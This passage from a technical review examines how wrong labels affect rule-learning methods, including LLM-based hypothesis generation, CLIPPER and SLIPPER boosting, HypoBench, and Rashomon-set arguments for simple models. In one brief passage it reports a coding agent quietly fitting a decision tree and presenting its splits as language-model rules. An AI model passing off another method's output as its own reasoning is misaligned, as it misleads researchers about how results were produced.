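HypoGeniC's steady performance under label noise is weak evidence of robustness. The researchers attribute it to the method's reliance on the language model's own abilities. If a method learns little from the labels, wrong labels can't lower its performance much, and with GPT-4o on Shoes, HypoGeniC did about as well as a coin toss. RIPPER, by contrast, started at 98% before losing 28 points in Phua's test.

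### What the solver charges for a rule

MAXSYNTH chooses the program with the lowest total of

program size + false positives + false negatives,

where size is roughly the number of conditions and conclusions in the rules. This makes it unprofitable to explain a single flipped label. A separate rule for one mislabelled shoe needs a conclusion and at least one condition, so it adds two to the total and removes one mistake. An extra condition that excludes one shoe adds one and removes one. Iterative Hypothesis Refinement has no such charge, so an exception that fixes one example always looks like an improvement.

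The penalty on conditions can also make the solver drop ones that belong in the rule. About 40 of the 80 shoes in the training set are unsuitable. If their attributes are spread evenly, on average fewer than one of these 40 will be an expensive, formal leather shoe in a colour other than black. The condition "black" therefore adds one to the penalty but prevents less than one mistake on average, so the solver will often leave it out. The paper's example of a learned program is even shorter, accepting any shoe that is expensive and formal, or very comfortable and made of synthetic leather. This would predict most labels correctly, but it would also accept expensive, formal shoes made of red canvas for a business meeting.

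Label noise makes the solver omit more conditions, for the same reason as with CORELS. To be worth including, a condition must prevent 1.25 true mistakes at a flip rate of 10%, and 1.67 at 20%.

### Ten examples, up to three of them wrong

Li and colleagues tested language models on ciphers and list operations at four noise levels. Their Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and the Keyboard cipher replaces alphabetical order with the order of keys on a keyboard. In the wrong examples, random letters or numbers replace parts of the output. The prompt warned that some examples might be wrong, and the models had to write a Python function straight away, without any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

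| Task | Model | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | GPT-4o | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| Caesar | DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
| Atbash | GPT-4o | 48.0 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| Atbash | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 16.7 |
| Keyboard | GPT-4o | 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Keyboard | DeepSeek-V3 | 25.0 | 15.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Lists | GPT-4o | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
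| Lists | DeepSeek-V3 | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |

On list tasks, both models' scores fell steadily as noise increased and were about 13 points lower at 30% noise. The cipher results show no common pattern. GPT-4o solved more Caesar tasks with one or two wrong examples than with none, while DeepSeek-V3's successes fell by more than three quarters.

The ban on reasoning explains these failures much better than missing information does. When DeepSeek-V3 could reason in writing first, it solved 80.5% of the Caesar tasks with one wrong example, and the wrong example lowered its score by 4 points, compared with 26 when it couldn't reason first. Even at 30% noise, seven of the ten words are intact and every letter in them has the same Caesar shift, so a short program that counted shifts would solve these tasks easily.

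The researchers also computed the consistency score, the share of tasks with the same outcome in both conditions, for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, at 10% noise:

| Task | Solved in both | Solved in neither | Lost with noise | Gained with noise | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atbash (100 tasks) | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 70.0% |
| Lists (250 tasks) | 165 | 54 | 25 | 6 | 87.6% |

On Atbash, R1 solved 65% of tasks in each condition, but 30 tasks changed from solved to unsolved or back. Li and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability under noise. However, all 100 Atbash tasks have the same hidden rule and differ only in their words. If R1 had a 65% chance of success on every attempt, the two conditions would be expected to differ on 45.5% of tasks (1 − 0.65² − 0.35²), more than the 30% observed. Some of the 30 changes would probably have occurred with a different set of correct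 examples too. A second run on clean examples would have provided a baseline for how many tasks change without noise.

The list results are better evidence that noise does harm, even though the consistency score is higher. The 250 tasks have different rules, and R1 lost four times as many tasks as it gained, so its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 68.4%.

### Errors that follow a rule of their own

In the arithmetic tasks, the hidden rule is addition in base 7, 8 or 9, and the wrong examples are ordinary base-10 sums. In base 8, for instance, 25 + 36 = 63, because 5 + 6 makes one eight with three left over, but a wrong example would give 61. Every sum involves a carry, so the right and wrong answers always differ.

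These errors are systematic. Suppose three of ten examples are wrong. If the errors are random, no simple rule explains all three, but if they are base-10 sums, ordinary addition does. The correct rule still fits the other seven examples, but the model has seen far more base-10 addition in training than base-8. The lender whose software recorded late repayments as defaults has the same problem, because a learner can learn the pattern in the errors instead of the correct one.

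Systematic errors should therefore be harder to handle than random ones, but Li and colleagues did not test this directly, because their arithmetic tasks never contained random errors. Their results do fit this expectation. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote out its reasoning and one example in ten was wrong, it lost 6, 13 and 14 points in bases 7, 8 and 9, and 4 to 8.5 points on the ciphers and lists. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

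GPT-4o's results are less informative because it solved at most 22% of the arithmetic tasks this way even with clean examples. In one failure, it was given ten correct base-9 sums and wrote the rule "add the numbers normally, then add 10", which fits only four of them. The correct answers exceed the normal sums by 1, 10 or 11, depending on which digits carry. The warning that some examples might be wrong may have made GPT-4o more likely to give a rule that contradicted most of them.

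### Splitting the examples

A model that sees all ten examples at once cannot avoid the wrong ones. To address this, Li and colleagues propose Sample-steered Rule Refinement, which splits the examples into two parts. The model writes one rule from each part and a third from all ten examples. The computer runs all three rules on the full set and keeps the best, and the model can then revise that rule up to three times.

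With one wrong example, one of the two parts must be clean. With two wrong examples and equal halves, the chance of a clean half drops to 44%, and with three, to 17%. The researchers report results for this method only with one wrong example in ten, where it should work best.

In that setting, GPT-4o solved 51% of the base-8 tasks with the method, compared with 8% using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 57.2% of the list tasks, compared with 40.4%. DeepSeek-V3 solved at least 94% of the tasks in every number base with the method. Across both models and all seven task types, the wrong example lowered the method's accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 5.5 for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers report 2.1 points for their method, but they appear to have counted gains as well as losses as positive changes.

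Most of the benefit came from the initial choice between three rules. On list tasks, GPT-4o reached 54.0% before making any revisions. A majority vote over several attempts reached only 42.4%, so extra attempts alone don't explain this result. Much of the advantage was also present without noise, when the method solved 58.8% of list tasks and step-by-step reasoning solved 45.6%. The method therefore finds rules better in general and also gives some protection against wrong examples.

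The revision step still has the flaw of Iterative Hypothesis Refinement. If the model has already found the true rule, that rule matches nine of the ten examples, and a revision can replace it only if it also matches the wrong example. The prompt even includes the statement that the model's current rule "is not correct".

### Rule recovery in HypoBench

HypoGeniC's flat line on Shoes and Zendo concerned predicted labels. A separate benchmark measures how much of the true rule the method finds, and there noise appears to do much more damage. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, generated datasets from known rules, for example that a student with an A in maths gets into college. Their *hypothesis discovery rate* is

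share of true features found × correctness of the relationships described.

If a rule depends on two features, and the model names both but gets one effect backwards, the rate is 1 × 0.5 = 50%. GPT-4o judges both the features and the effects. On a five-point scale, its ratings of the effects were within one point of the human consensus 78% of the time, while two human annotators were within one point of each other 97% of the time.

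The easiest tasks have one relevant feature, no label noise and no distractors, which are features irrelevant to the label. The harder ones flip 10%, 20% or 30% of labels or add 3, 6 or 10 distractors. These are the discovery rates for HypoGeniC with two language models:

| Language model | Easiest tasks | With label noise | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 93.8% | 40.0% | 38.3% |
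| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 36.2% | 41.7% |

The last two columns presumably show the highest level of each difficulty. The benchmark's best-known figure, a discovery rate of 38.8%, comes from rules that combine several features in a deeper decision tree, not from wrong labels.

Noise may not explain the whole fall from 93.8% to 40.0%. In the college admission data, the experimenters changed one source of difficulty at a time, so those datasets show the effect of flipped labels alone. In the election and personality data, they combined each flip rate with 5 to 20 features per text and removed up to 30% of the weights in the underlying rule. If the published average includes both kinds of data, the noisy tasks also had harder rules than the easiest tasks.

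Distractors (irrelevant features) did about as much harm as flipped labels, although they leave every label correct. They give a learner more opportunities to find a pattern that fits by chance. Label noise made this problem worse in decision trees, but HypoBench does not separately report results for distractors and label noise combined.

The discovery rate also misses some of the damage. HypoGeniC keeps up to 20 hypotheses, and the rate does not fall if false ones are listed with the true ones, but a person reading the list could not ignore the false ones. Across all settings, the method found 93% to 98% of the relevant features but scored only 43% to 48% on the relationships. A rejected student would usually be told the right feature, but often with a wrong or incomplete account of how it mattered.

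### Errors made while reading the features

Testing a rule on text often requires a language model to extract the features first. Yang and colleagues' solver depends on this step, as does EXPERIGEN, a system described in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026). One part of EXPERIGEN proposes a hypothesis, for example that counterarguments with citations are more persuasive. Another part has a language model record whether each text contains a citation, then runs a statistical test.

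The researchers flipped 10% or 20% of these yes/no records at random and left the outcome labels alone. This is feature noise, so the results are not directly comparable with those for flipped labels. Accuracy is for test data from a different source or period:

| Feature records flipped | Headlines: accuracy | Headlines: significant hypotheses | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: significant hypotheses |
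|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.2% | 18 | 85.1% | 16 |
| 10% | 63.8% | 15 | 82.4% | 13 |
| 20% | 61.2% | 12 | 79.6% | 10 |

The headline task is to predict which of two headlines gets more clicks, and the review task is to detect fake hotel reviews. At 20% noise, accuracy fell by 4 to 5.5 points, but the number of significant hypotheses, which serve as the system's explanations, fell by a third or more.

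Flipped feature values make a real effect look smaller because they mix the groups that the test compares. If half of the texts contain citations, flipping 20% of the feature values shrinks the measured difference in outcomes between the two groups to 60% of its true size, just as flipping 20% of the outcome labels would. The difference shrinks more when the feature is rare. If only 10% of texts contain citations, fewer than a third of the texts marked "yes" actually contain them, and the measured difference falls to 28% of its true size, compared with 60% for flipped outcome labels.

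The data are real and the true rules are unknown, so a lost hypothesis may have been false to begin with. The row with no added flips also contains errors. The language models that Sengupta and colleagues tested as feature extractors had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.80 when compared with expert annotations. Real extraction errors are unlikely to be random, since some features, such as metaphor, are harder to judge than others.

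The study also tested learning from mistakes in EXPERIGEN, which normally shows its hypothesis writer five random cases at a time. When the researchers instead favoured cases that the current hypotheses got wrong, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.4% on headlines and from 85.1% to 78.2% on reviews. They attribute this to a growing overlap between the remaining errors and patterns the system had already found. Mislabelled cases would have a similar effect, both here and in Narrative Learning.

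### Reasoning models and newer systems

The DeepSeek model in HypoBench reasons before it answers, which Liu and colleagues suggest makes it particularly sensitive to noise. With noisy labels, its discovery rate fell further than GPT-4o-mini's, but it had started almost 19 points higher and was still 4 points ahead. The list tasks show the same pattern. One wrong example lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 7.6 points and that of DeepSeek-V3 with split examples by 2.8, but R1 still solved more of the noisy tasks.

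*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) reports that reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not closely related in AI agents that use tools. Its explanation is that reasoning models often invent reasons why the noise makes sense. The noise was in users' messages and tool output, so the result is only an analogy, but a model that did the same while writing rules would produce exceptions for wrong examples.

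Liu and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3 the complete training data for some of their synthetic tasks. It named nearly all the relevant features, but its average discovery rate was 52%. On the election data it scored 100% at the easiest level and 40% at the hardest. The hardest level adds 10% label noise, distractors and missing weights, so the difference does not isolate the effect of label noise.

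All these models are now well behind the best available. In *ALBI* (2026), GPT 5.4 Pro, Claude and Gemini wrote logic programs from examples and solved as many problems as Popper, a conventional solver, usually within one or two attempts. Popper was much faster, averaging 82 seconds compared with 334 for the fastest language model. *ALBI* measured success and speed, and no known study has repeated the wrong-example tests with models this strong. Newer models may well avoid GPT-4o's mistakes in base-9 arithmetic, but requiring any model to revise its rule until it fits every example will still push it away from the true rule when an example is wrong.

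## CLIPPER and what a language model's prior knowledge adds to rule learning

CLIPPER collects simple rules that may each have exceptions, and uses the training data to decide how much each one counts. Kumar and colleagues published it in October 2026, and their experiments give the clearest evidence so far of when a language model finds better rules than a classical search. They did not flip labels in any experiment in the paper or its appendices, so the claims about noise below are inferred from CLIPPER's design.

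### One round of CLIPPER

CLIPPER reuses nearly all of SLIPPER, which Cohen and Singer (1999), in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner*, built by boosting a greedy rule search. Every training row has a weight, and the weights start out so that both classes have the same total. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program draws up to 100 rows at random, favouring the heavier ones.
2. It sends them to a coding model, by default Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and requests one rule for the rarer class. The rule is a Python function that checks several conditions joined by "and".
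3. It runs the function on all the training rows, including those the model never saw.
4. If the rule passes a test, the program keeps it and gives it a weight. If not, the round only adjusts the default score.
5. The program lowers the weights of rows that the rule got right and raises those of rows it got wrong.

To classify a new case, the program adds the weights of all matching rules to the default score and checks whether the total is positive.

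A rule's weight depends on p, the total weight of the rarer-class rows it covers, and q, the total weight of the other rows it covers. With n training rows, the formula is

α = ½ ln[(p + ε) / (q + ε)], where ε = 1 / (2n).

Suppose 500 of the lender's 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and each row starts with a weight of 0.001. The model proposes the rule "two or more missed payments", which covers 200 borrowers who defaulted and 50 who repaid. Then p = 0.2, q = 0.05 and α = ½ ln(0.2005 / 0.0505) = 0.69. The program multiplies the weights of the 200 defaults by e^−0.69, which halves them, and doubles the weights of the 50 repayments. Each group now has a total weight of 0.1, so the next sample will contain about as many exceptions to the rule as cases that fit it.

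Apart from the small ε, this weight is half the log-odds of default among the borrowers the rule covers. Wrong labels therefore shrink it, as they shrink the weights in logistic regression. At a flip rate of 0.2, the rule would cover about 170 recorded defaults and 80 recorded repayments, and α would fall to 0.38.

The test in step 4 requires √p − √q to exceed the difference between the square roots of the two classes' total weights. When the classes have equal total weight, as they do at the start, a rule passes if it covers more weight in defaults than in repayments.

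SLIPPER follows the same procedure as CLIPPER but finds each rule by adding and pruning conditions. The comparison is therefore controlled, with the small exception that CLIPPER always gets at least two rounds, even when cross-validation would choose fewer.

In a less controlled setup, Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents and asked for readable rules. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent called Sol installed standard machine-learning software. In one of these, it fitted a decision tree and copied the splits out as if-then rules. When the researchers banned this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. A rule that seems to come from a language model may therefore come from a decision tree, and would then share a tree's weaknesses under noise.

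### Few rows and plain text

The main experiments used eight real tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a customer will leave a phone company or a defendant will reoffend. For each training size, the researchers drew ten training sets and tested on a fixed quarter of the data. These are the average error rates, in per cent, on the seven datasets with enough rows for every size:

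| Training rows | SLIPPER, all rows | CLIPPER, samples only | CLIPPER with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| 250 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| 500 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 22.4 |
| 600 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| 1,200 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| 2,000 | 21.3 | 22.4 | 21.6 |

When SLIPPER was limited to samples of 100 rows, like CLIPPER, CLIPPER had the lower error at all nine training-set sizes tested. At 1,200 rows, CLIPPER's error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%. When SLIPPER could use every row, it matched CLIPPER at about 500 rows, and its error was 1.1 points lower at 2,000.

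Showing the model more rows did not reduce its error. On a separate group of ten datasets, the error rose slightly, from 20.5% with 100 rows to 20.8% with 200 and 20.9% with 400. The model miscounts in long samples, which probably contributes to the increase.

The hints in the last column make up for much of this. They list the best single condition for each feature, which SLIPPER's search computes from the full data. The language model then chooses and combines conditions. With hints, CLIPPER outperformed SLIPPER up to 1,200 rows.

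CLIPPER's advantage over SLIPPER was larger on text than on tabular data. Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on two spam datasets and three of customer reviews, and gave both the same set of words from each document. With 50 training documents, CLIPPER's error was 29.3% and SLIPPER's was 34.2%. With 750, the gap widened, with errors of 16.4% and 26.0%, whereas on tabular data more rows had closed it. When CLIPPER could read the raw text, its error with 750 documents was 14.8%.

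The YouTube spam dataset inflates this result. On it, SLIPPER got worse with more data and reached an error of 34.0%, compared with 8.3% for CLIPPER and 6.6% for a classical tree learner. Without that dataset, the gap between SLIPPER and CLIPPER on raw text at 750 documents would be under 8 points instead of 11.

These public benchmarks may also have been in the language model's training data. On economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training cutoff, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% with raw text and 9.0% with word sets alone, compared with 8.4% for SLIPPER. The task was to identify papers that use machine learning, and a few keywords may be enough to do that, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that memorization explains the larger gaps on the public benchmarks.

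### Hiding the names

Baker disguised datasets so that language models could not use what they already knew, and Kumar and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps CLIPPER. They replaced the names of datasets, features, categories and classes with meaningless codes, left the numbers unchanged, and ran CLIPPER on the same 250-row training sets. Average error over all eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, an increase of 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.2.

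With hidden names, CLIPPER loses its advantage and has a higher error than SLIPPER. SLIPPER, which doesn't use the meaning of names, had an error of 23.1% on the same datasets at that size.

The effect varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Real names | Hidden names | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water safety | 38.8% | 42.1% | +3.3 (1.2) |
| Phone customers leaving | 22.2% | 24.9% | +2.7 (0.4) |
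| Reoffending | 33.5% | 36.0% | +2.5 (0.5) |
| High income | 17.6% | 19.7% | +2.2 (0.3) |
| Bank marketing | 11.3% | 12.4% | +1.1 (0.3) |
| Home-equity credit | 33.1% | 33.3% | +0.2 (0.6) |
| Stroke | 6.1% | 5.4% | −0.6 (0.3) |
| College attendance | 19.0% | 16.8% | −2.2 (1.1) |

On the college data, the real names apparently misled the model, although the difference is only about two standard errors. The stroke result means little because several methods scored exactly 4.9% in every run, probably by never predicting a stroke. The version with hidden names may just have predicted strokes less often.

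A second system relies even more heavily on feature names. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) have a language model write simple conditions from the feature names alone. Their program, LLMT, then arranges the conditions into a small tree using the Gini criterion and a handful of labelled examples. With two examples per class, LLMT averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight datasets, compared with 67.6% for logistic regression and 63.7% for an ordinary decision tree.

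LLMT's lead over logistic regression shrinks quickly as labels accumulate. On diabetes data, LLMT scored 76.4% with four patients and 77.0% with 32, while logistic regression rose from 61.8% to 74.8%. With 48 examples from a nursery-school admissions dataset, logistic regression was ahead, at 85.5% to 84.0%. LLMT's accuracy comes largely from the names, and extra labels add little.

The language model's prior knowledge was poor for the home-equity data. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify the applicants directly. It was right 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and classified 81% of a balanced test set as risky. They then had it write ten yes/no features in English, such as "Net Fraction Of Revolving Burden > 40", and fitted a logistic regression to the answers. Accuracy reached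 69.0% after up to 15 rounds of revising the features in response to errors.

Each of the three test sets had only about 100 applicants, but an 18-point gain is too large to attribute to small samples. CLIPPER did almost as well on the same credit data when the names were hidden, which fits the same explanation. The useful information in that data came from the labels, so a language model would have little else to use if they were wrong.

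A language model is therefore most likely to improve on a classical search when there are fewer than about 500 rows, when the feature names are meaningful and accurate, or when the input is text.

### When an expectation meets a wrong label

Prior knowledge could help a language model ignore a wrong label. For example, suppose a group of borrowers either all default or all repay, and someone is 90% sure before seeing any labels that they default, odds of 9 to 1. If each label is wrong with probability r, each label that contradicts this belief divides the odds by (1 − r) / r, and each label that supports it multiplies them by the same amount.

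At r = 0.2, that factor is 4. If three of five labels are repayments and two are defaults, the net effect is that of one repayment label, and the odds are still 9 to 4 in favour of default. Repayments must outnumber defaults by two to change the conclusion. At r = 0.4, the factor is only 1.5 and the required margin rises to six, so a prior expectation has more influence when the labels are noisier.

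The same calculation can give the wrong answer when the expectation is mistaken. If the five borrowers missed payments during a postal strike and all repaid, the three repayment labels are correct, but the calculation still favours default. With more rows, correct labels will eventually outweigh a mistaken expectation, but CLIPPER's advantage is greatest when there are few rows.

Language models don't calculate odds this way, so it is unclear whether they behave similarly. If they do, hiding informative names should hurt CLIPPER's performance more as labels get noisier. Repeating the hidden-names test with 0%, 20% and 40% of training labels flipped would check this.

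LLMT includes such overruling by design. Once the tree is complete, the language model takes the conditions leading to each leaf and outputs its confidence in every possible label. If its confidence in a different label exceeds 70%, the program replaces the leaf's original label. With two examples per class, a leaf's label often depends on a single record. This step raised accuracy by 8% on the diabetes data and 2% on a spam dataset, but those experiments used the datasets' original labels, so the gain may come from correcting for unrepresentative samples instead of wrong labels. The step would also replace correct labels when the model was confident in a different one.

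In *When Interpretability Meets Noise*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present HDRL, a text framework designed to handle wrong labels. HDRL first cleans up the input using rule templates and a language model, then learns logical rules that explain the predictions. They report high accuracy and strong robustness in a range of noisy conditions. HDRL also contains a neural network and its own method of learning from noisy labels, so its overall robustness does not show how much the language model contributed.

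### Scoring every row and chasing the wrong ones

CLIPPER has a second possible defence, because it scores each rule on all the training rows. Suppose the model sees five borrowers with an unusual combination of features, all wrongly recorded as defaults, and writes a rule that predicts default for such borrowers. If the full file of 1,000 contains 45 more of them, all of whom repaid, about nine of those will also have flipped labels. The rule then covers 14 recorded defaults and 36 recorded repayments, so it fails the test.

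With only 100 training rows, the sample is the whole file, so the extra scoring adds no information. A rule that covers just those five mislabelled rows would pass with a weight of ½ ln 11 = 1.20, well above the 0.69 of the good rule about missed payments. Such rules should be less common because the prompt includes an instruction to cover a large cluster. But the extra scoring protects least on small datasets, where CLIPPER otherwise does best.

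The model can also fit noise by adding conditions to a rule. In one published run on the income data, it used a tool that reports how much weight a draft rule covers. Its draft for high earners required marriage, a degree and a 40-hour week, and the reported weights correspond to 17 high earners and eight others. It then added a minimum age of 30, which removed two of the eight others and none of the high earners. The age limit is plausible, but flipping 20% of the labels would typically change five of these 25, so the draft would often cover high earners mislabeled as exceptions, whom the model could exclude by adding conditions.

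Reweighting adds to the problem, as it does in other kinds of boosting. *The SLIPPER Rule Learning System*, the software's web page, describes its method as a variant of AdaBoost, one of the boosters that fail on Long and Servedio's examples. Suppose CLIPPER has already found rules that perfectly separate the lender's 500 defaults from its 500 repayments, and 20% of the labels are wrong. Reweighting doubles the weight of the 100 defaults recorded as repayments and halves the weight of the other 400. Mislabelled rows then hold a third of the total weight, so about 33 of the next 100 rows shown to the model will have wrong labels.

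Selecting only the worst errors is even riskier. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps up to ten rules in English. A language model judges whether each rule points to one class, points to the other or does not apply to a text, and a logistic regression learns the weights. The program then selects the 20 training texts with the largest errors and prompts a language model for new rules to handle them. If 10% of labels are flipped, a training set of 200 texts has about 20 wrong labels, enough to fill the whole selection once the rules predict the correct labels well.

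RLIE has some protection because it returns the version that scored best on separate validation data, and its regression can shrink a useless rule's weight to zero. The regression is also better than a language model at combining rules. In detecting fake hotel reviews with DeepSeek-V3.2, the regression was 70.9% accurate, while the language model was 65.7% accurate when it applied the same rules and 65.4% when it was also given their weights. RLIE's main experiments did not include flipped labels.

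Kumar and colleagues also ran CLIPPER with *set covering*, a simpler method that removes the rows a new rule covers instead of reweighting them. Later rules would then fit fewer wrong labels. In the lender's file, the perfect rules would remove the 100 mislabelled defaults along with the other rows they cover, and 20% of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

Set covering would also admit fewer false rules. If ten borrowers all repaid, a rule that predicts default for them passes under set covering only if at least six of their labels flipped, which has a probability of 0.6% at r = 0.2. With boosting, after just one rejected rule, each flipped row outside the perfect rules weighs twice as much as a correctly labelled one. Four flips would then be enough, and the probability rises to 12%.

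Most of these false rules would have too little weight to override the default score, so the predictions would hardly change. But anyone reading the model would find false reasons for refusing a loan. On the original labels, set covering was about as accurate as boosting, with an error of 23.0% against 23.2% at 250 rows and 22.5% against 22.4% at 1,200. Set covering therefore looks like the safer choice for CLIPPER when labels are noisy, though nobody has tested this.

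## Why noisy datasets often favour simple models

CLIPPER can pick up false rules that hardly change its predictions. Other learners have a similar problem, because noise lets many models fit the data about equally well. If some of those models are short enough to read, choosing one reduces accuracy only slightly. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, use this to argue that noisy data are a technical reason to prefer readable models, in addition to the legal and ethical reasons.

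### The set of good models

The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a class whose training error is within a tolerance θ of the lowest in the class. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to the set. For example, with ten yes/no features, there are 42 decision trees that ask at most one question. If six of them, including the best, have errors within θ of the lowest, the ratio is 6/42, or 14%.

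By the error formula given earlier, symmetric label flips multiply the gap between any two models' error rates by 1 − 2r. This shrinks the gaps, so the set of models within a fixed tolerance of the best one grows. At r = 0.2, a tolerance of 3 points on noisy labels includes models that are up to 5 points worse than the best on clean labels.

Semenova and colleagues checked this by listing every good tree up to four levels deep on 12 datasets. They flipped up to 25% of the labels, making 25 noisy copies of each dataset at each noise level. On average, the number of good trees rose with noise. Datasets that were hard to predict even before labels were flipped, such as the COMPAS records of reoffending and the FICO credit data, had more good trees than easy ones such as Car Evaluation.

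### From noise to a simpler class

Their main argument has four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's loss, which is 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one.
2. Higher variance makes training error a worse guide to error on new data.
3. An analyst notices the gap during validation and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is good, so an even simpler model may do as well.

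Step 1 is proved for symmetric flips, for flip rates that depend on the features, and for label errors concentrated near the boundary between classes. The variance of the loss is e(1 − e) for a model with error e. If the model's clean error is 10%, the variance is 0.09. At a flip rate of r = 0.2, its recorded error rises to 26% and the variance to 0.19.

For step 2, Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model whose error on the whole population is close to the best satisfies

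true error − training error ≤ (2 / 3n) ln(R / δ) + √[(2σ² / n) ln(R / δ)],

where n is the number of records, R the number of such models and σ² their largest loss variance. With n = 1,000, R = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and the two variances above, the limit rises from 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points. A higher limit does not prove that the gap itself grows, so this step also needs experiments. On four real datasets, the gap between training and validation accuracy did widen with noise for trees of a fixed depth.

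The researchers simulated step 3, which describes what a sensible analyst would do, by choosing tree depth through cross-validation. As they flipped more labels, the chosen depth fell, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, used fewer of them. An analyst who keeps the default settings skips this step. Phua's unpruned tree, which lost 30 points with 30% of labels flipped, was probably built this way.

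Semenova and colleagues prove step 4 for complete trees, in which every branch has the same depth, under two main conditions. There must be enough useless features that no good tree can be built from them alone, and every leaf of every good tree must classify at least θn more records correctly than incorrectly. They consider both conditions realistic, but the second is demanding at θ = 5%, the tolerance they use in their experiments. A complete tree with four levels has 16 leaves, so its correct predictions must outnumber its mistakes by at least 80% of the data. This means a training error of at most 10%, which excludes four-level trees on noisy data. Trees with five or more levels can't meet the condition at all, so the proof doesn't cover them at that tolerance.

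In experiments on 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the maximum tree depth rose from one to seven. On six datasets, a similar ratio that counts distinct sets of predictions fell as the number of non-zero weights in linear models rose from one to four. Much of the decline is due to the growing size of the model classes. With ten yes/no features, there are 42 trees of depth one or less, 14,442 of depth two or less and about 1.08 billion of depth three or less. A simpler class can therefore have a higher ratio but contain fewer good models.

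The argument also depends on whether simple models can approximate complex ones. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, states that if there are many good complex models, some of them probably lie close to a simple one, provided the simple class is flexible enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the opposite case, in which a complicated function determines the labels without noise and the Rashomon set can be extremely small.

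Semenova and colleagues prove more directly that adding random noise to the features increases the Rashomon ratio, but only for ridge regression, a linear model that predicts a numerical outcome and penalises large weights. The added noise acts like a stronger penalty. The proof does not cover flipped class labels.

### Wrong labels and unpredictable outcomes

Semenova and colleagues use "noise" for both wrong labels and outcomes that the features cannot determine. For example, whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on finding a job the following month, which no record can show in advance. Both kinds of noise make labels vary among people with similar records, but they have different consequences for the choice of model.

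Suppose a complex model has an error rate of 5% on clean labels and a simple one 10%. If 20% of the labels are flipped, including those in the test data, the recorded error rates become 23% and 26%, a gap of only 3 points. If the flipped labels are recording errors, the simple model still makes 5 more mistakes per 100 applicants. If they reflect real chance in the outcomes, it makes only 3 more. Similar scores on noisy data are therefore a stronger reason to choose the simple model when outcomes are unpredictable than when records are poor.

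Rudin's main example has both problems. Starting in 2007, her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York City from typed trouble tickets and electrical records dating to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could discuss the logistic regression model with the team, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and improve the predictions.

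Rudin recommends optimised sparse trees and additive models (the family that includes explainable boosting machines) over some other simple models. Rudin thinks ordinary linear models are often too rigid, and CART, the classic tree algorithm, does not search for the best tree overall.

### Equal accuracy with different reasons

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a readable model but harder to trust its reasons. Suppose a lender has 20 past borrowers, and exactly those with two or more missed payments defaulted:

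| Two or more missed payments | Debts above 40% of income | Borrowers | True defaults | Recorded defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No | No | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Consider two short decision lists:

- List A: if the borrower missed two or more payments, predict default. Otherwise, predict repayment.
- List B: if debts exceed 40% of income, predict default. Otherwise, predict repayment.

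List A classifies all 20 borrowers correctly on the true labels, and list B classifies 16 correctly. On the recorded labels, which contain two errors, each list gets 18 right. The lists disagree about four borrowers. Another six would be refused under either list, but they would be advised to pay on time under A and to reduce their debts under B.

Only flips among the four disputed borrowers affect the comparison, because any other flip changes both lists' scores equally. List B ties or wins if at least two of the four labels flip, which has a probability of 5% at r = 0.1 and 35% at r = 0.3. More records would make this less likely, unless the two conditions predicted default equally well. In that case, even perfect labels could not determine which reason to give.

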